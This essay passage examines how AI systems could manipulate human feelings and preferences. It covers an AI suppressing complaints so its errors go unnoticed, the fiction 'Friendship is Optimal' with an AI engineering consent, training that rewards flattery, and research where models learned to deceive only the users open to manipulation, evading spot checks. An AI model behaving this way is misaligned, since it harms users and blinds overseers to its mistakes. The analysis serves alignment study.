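A reader who commented on Loosemore's essay objected that the smiley faces and the dopamine drip are only illustrations. The reader argued that someone can probably guard against any particular disaster after hearing about it, but that there are too many ways to fail for anyone to prevent them all by imagining them. Loosemore thinks he has a general answer. He would build the AI's motives from a large number of weak constraints instead of one explicit goal, so that no single faulty goal could take over. He notes that about seven billion people already have minds of this kind. Their existence shows that the design can produce intelligence, but people with power over others have often treated them terribly, so it doesn't show that the design produces kindness.

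### A mistake that removes its own evidence

The history of these proposals suggests an argument for barring an AI from controlling human emotions, and the argument doesn't depend on any theory of wellbeing. An AI may have a slightly wrong idea of happiness, and people usually reveal such mistakes by complaining. If the AI also controls how people feel, it can remove the complaints without fixing the mistake.

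Suppose an AI looks after 1,000 people and treats calm as happiness. It steers them away from anything exciting, and 200 of them become restless. If half of the restless people complain, the builders receive 100 complaints and have good reason to look for an error. Now suppose the AI can also act on people's emotions. Restlessness is the opposite of calm, so the AI treats it as unhappiness and relieves it in 95% of cases. Only 10 people remain restless and 5 complain, which the builders could easily put down to a few people being hard to please. The AI has removed most of the evidence of its error without trying to hide anything, because it was doing its job as it understood it.

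Ordinary software errors are often harmless because somebody notices the result. One of Loosemore's critics mentioned the mathematician George Dantzig, who used a computer to work out an ideal weight-loss diet for himself. The diet called for 500 gallons of vinegar, and his wife Anne could laugh it off. An AI that controlled her feelings might have made her content to pour the vinegar, leaving the error uncorrected.

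The AI can also hide a mistake by using a simulation to keep people from learning what it has done, or by changing what they care about. If it instead gave the 200 restless people something exciting to do, their complaints would stop because it had fixed the problem. The argument therefore supports a rule against using any method to make people stop minding a problem that remains. The brain ban covers only some of these methods. It also covers cases to which the argument barely applies, such as relieving a grief unrelated to the AI, provided the AI can do so without making the person more tolerant in general.

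The weight of the argument depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. Suppose control over feelings would add 10 units of good if the AI's idea of happiness is right, but do 200 units of harm if it is wrong, because nobody would correct the mistake. If *p* is the chance that it is wrong, control is worth having only if 10(1 − *p*) is more than 200*p*, so *p* has to be below 10/210, or slightly under 5%. The AI's confidence wouldn't show that *p* is this low, since an AI with a wrong idea of happiness could be just as confident.

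The builders could relax the rule as they gained evidence that the AI was reliable. But that evidence would have to come from people whose feelings the AI had left alone. Ten years of contented users would be weak evidence of reliability if the AI had been making them content.

### An AI that has to get permission

The consent rule seems to help with this problem, because Ana can refuse. The 2012 story "Friendship is Optimal", written under the name Iceman, explores what an AI might do to stop someone like her from refusing. The AI in the story runs an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and its goal is to satisfy everyone's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best by uploading people's minds into the game, which destroys their bodies. According to the story's TV Tropes page, the AI may not coerce anyone into uploading, and it may alter a person's mind only with spoken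 or written consent.

The AI follows the wording of these rules. Consent to uploading doesn't have to be informed, so saying the right words is enough. The AI gets a man called Lars drunk to make him easier to persuade, and he agrees to become a pony. His first month is miserable. He then learns that the AI could have altered his brain so that he enjoyed being a pony, and that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the alteration, then realises that it did. The AI makes the change he asks for.

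A story can show that a rule doesn't achieve what its author wanted, though it can't show what a real AI would do. A proper standard of consent would rule out the agreement Lars gave while drunk. It wouldn't so clearly rule out his second request, because by then he was sober, knew what the alteration would do and had an excellent reason to want it. The problem with the second request seems to be that the AI let him suffer for a month so that he would make it.

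Ana could face the same problem under a consent rule. If the AI can make her much happier by acting on her brain, and needs only her permission, then her grief is useful to it, because finding her company and work might make her just comfortable enough to refuse the electrode. If its incentive to get her permission were strong enough, the AI would be slow to find her a job.

The builders could reduce this incentive by designing the AI so that nothing it gains through her consent counts as a reason to seek it. The AI would still help her as well as it could by other means, answer her questions, and act on her brain only if she raised the subject and asked. This is harder to build than a rule that only checks whether she agreed. But without something like it, a consent rule gives a powerful AI a reason to change people's circumstances or opinions until they agree.

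Readers have argued about whether an influence rule would have protected Lars. One view in a long forum discussion was that the AI may tell him facts he doesn't know, point out that his preferences conflict, or offer him new moral arguments, because the person he becomes then follows from the person he was. Under this view, the AI may not exploit a side effect, such as by humming a tune that happens to overwrite one of his preferences through a flaw in his brain.

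An opponent answered that nobody's preferences are fully consistent, and that a much more intelligent AI could exploit each inconsistency. It could lead Lars to nearly any conclusion by small, reasonable steps, without the tune. On this view, people can't forbid a superior intelligence from "hacking" them because they can't define hacking precisely enough.

This objection shows that the influence rule doesn't guarantee where a person will end up. But forbidding the tune is still useful, because Lars can stop listening to an argument, ask someone else about it or notice a bad step. The rule would work better if it also covered how the AI chose its arguments, not just whether they were true.

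The story also shows that a rule about human minds does little to correct an AI's other aims. The AI never alters anyone without consent, but it destroys everything in the universe that doesn't meet its definition of a human, including other intelligent species, to get material for more computers. Gwern reports in *MLP* that the story split its readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. If many people would call the outcome a utopia, the builders of a real AI couldn't count on everyone noticing that something had gone wrong.

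### Systems that learn to win approval

The story includes a second AI, which learned about human wishes from smiling people and was about to release a plague that would force everyone to grin. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), the story's author traces that scene to Yudkowsky's writing and no longer finds it convincing. The language model GPT-4 gives a pretty good answer when asked in a neutral way what people want, apparently because it learned from human writing. The author concludes that aligning AI with human values looks much easier than people expected.

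*Constitutional AI Alignment* also claims that language models already understand human morality in detail, so developers mainly need words that point to the right part of that knowledge. Even a short instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible works surprisingly well. This makes the mistake of the molecular smiley faces less likely, but it doesn't ensure that a model will act on what it understands. The same essay warns that neither models that imitate people nor models trained to maximise a reward behave well by default.

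Flattery is a familiar example of the gap. A chatbot whose training rewarded answers that people liked may praise a writer's dull novel even though it can explain why false praise is bad for him. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

That model gave people what they already tended to approve of. A system could go further and change what they approve of. Suppose a novelist likes 60% of a chatbot's honest comments and, at first, only 50% of its flattery. After two flattering conversations he gets used to praise and likes 90% of it. If the developers reward the system for approval over ten conversations, honesty earns 6 points. Flattery earns 1 point in the first two conversations and 7.2 in the other eight, for a total of 8.2. Training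 would favour flattery, though nobody asked the system to change the novelist's tastes. If the developers rewarded only the first conversation, honesty would score higher, with 0.6 points to flattery's 0.5.

Most methods of training AI assume that people's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and show that the usual methods can then reward a system for influencing what people want. They compare eight ways of defining what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the AI too averse to risk. Desire theorists have the same difficulty with the pill that replaces a man's attachments.

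Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When at most 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick out those users and behaved well with the rest, so spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Real people might react differently, but the result still counts against relying on aims alone when developers measure success by approval, because a system can learn the wrong aim from a measure that looks reasonable.

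### Where lawmakers and developers draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to the influence rule. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's introductory text mentions both virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces as technologies that could make such manipulation easier, so it treats influence through the senses as a risk too.

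The ban might still not cover the secret simulation. Ana would make many decisions she wouldn't otherwise have made, but a hedonist could argue that she suffers no significant harm because she is happier. An electrode that lifted her mood without changing any of her decisions would be even less likely to be covered, because the article concerns behaviour rather than feelings. The introductory text also exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if it follows medical standards, such as getting the patient's explicit consent. The Act therefore leaves room for the consent rule in medicine.

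The AI developer Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes it as a document of about 22,000 words that explains the reasons for many of its instructions, in the hope that a capable model will apply them sensibly in new situations. This general approach resembles relying on aims alone, because most of the document is meant to give Claude good values and judgement.

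The constitution's guidance on manipulation, however, is close to the influence rule. Under the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Influence that Claude would be reluctant to disclose is treated as a warning sign. Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing, avoid flattery, and not encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude wouldn't be lying if it played Ana's brother at her request.

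Endorsement on reflection, like later endorsement, is good evidence only if the AI hasn't produced it. Claude can't rewrite Ana's brain, so her considered opinion is still some evidence of what is good for her.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the versions from late 2025, models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Models should also avoid flattery and support users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging emotional dependence on the model. This too is mainly an influence rule, with some concern for wellbeing added. Neither company's document contains anything like a brain ban, which is unsurprising because their chatbots reach people only through words, images and sound.

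Unlike the AI Act, these documents are the companies' own standards, and they work only as well as the training does. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.
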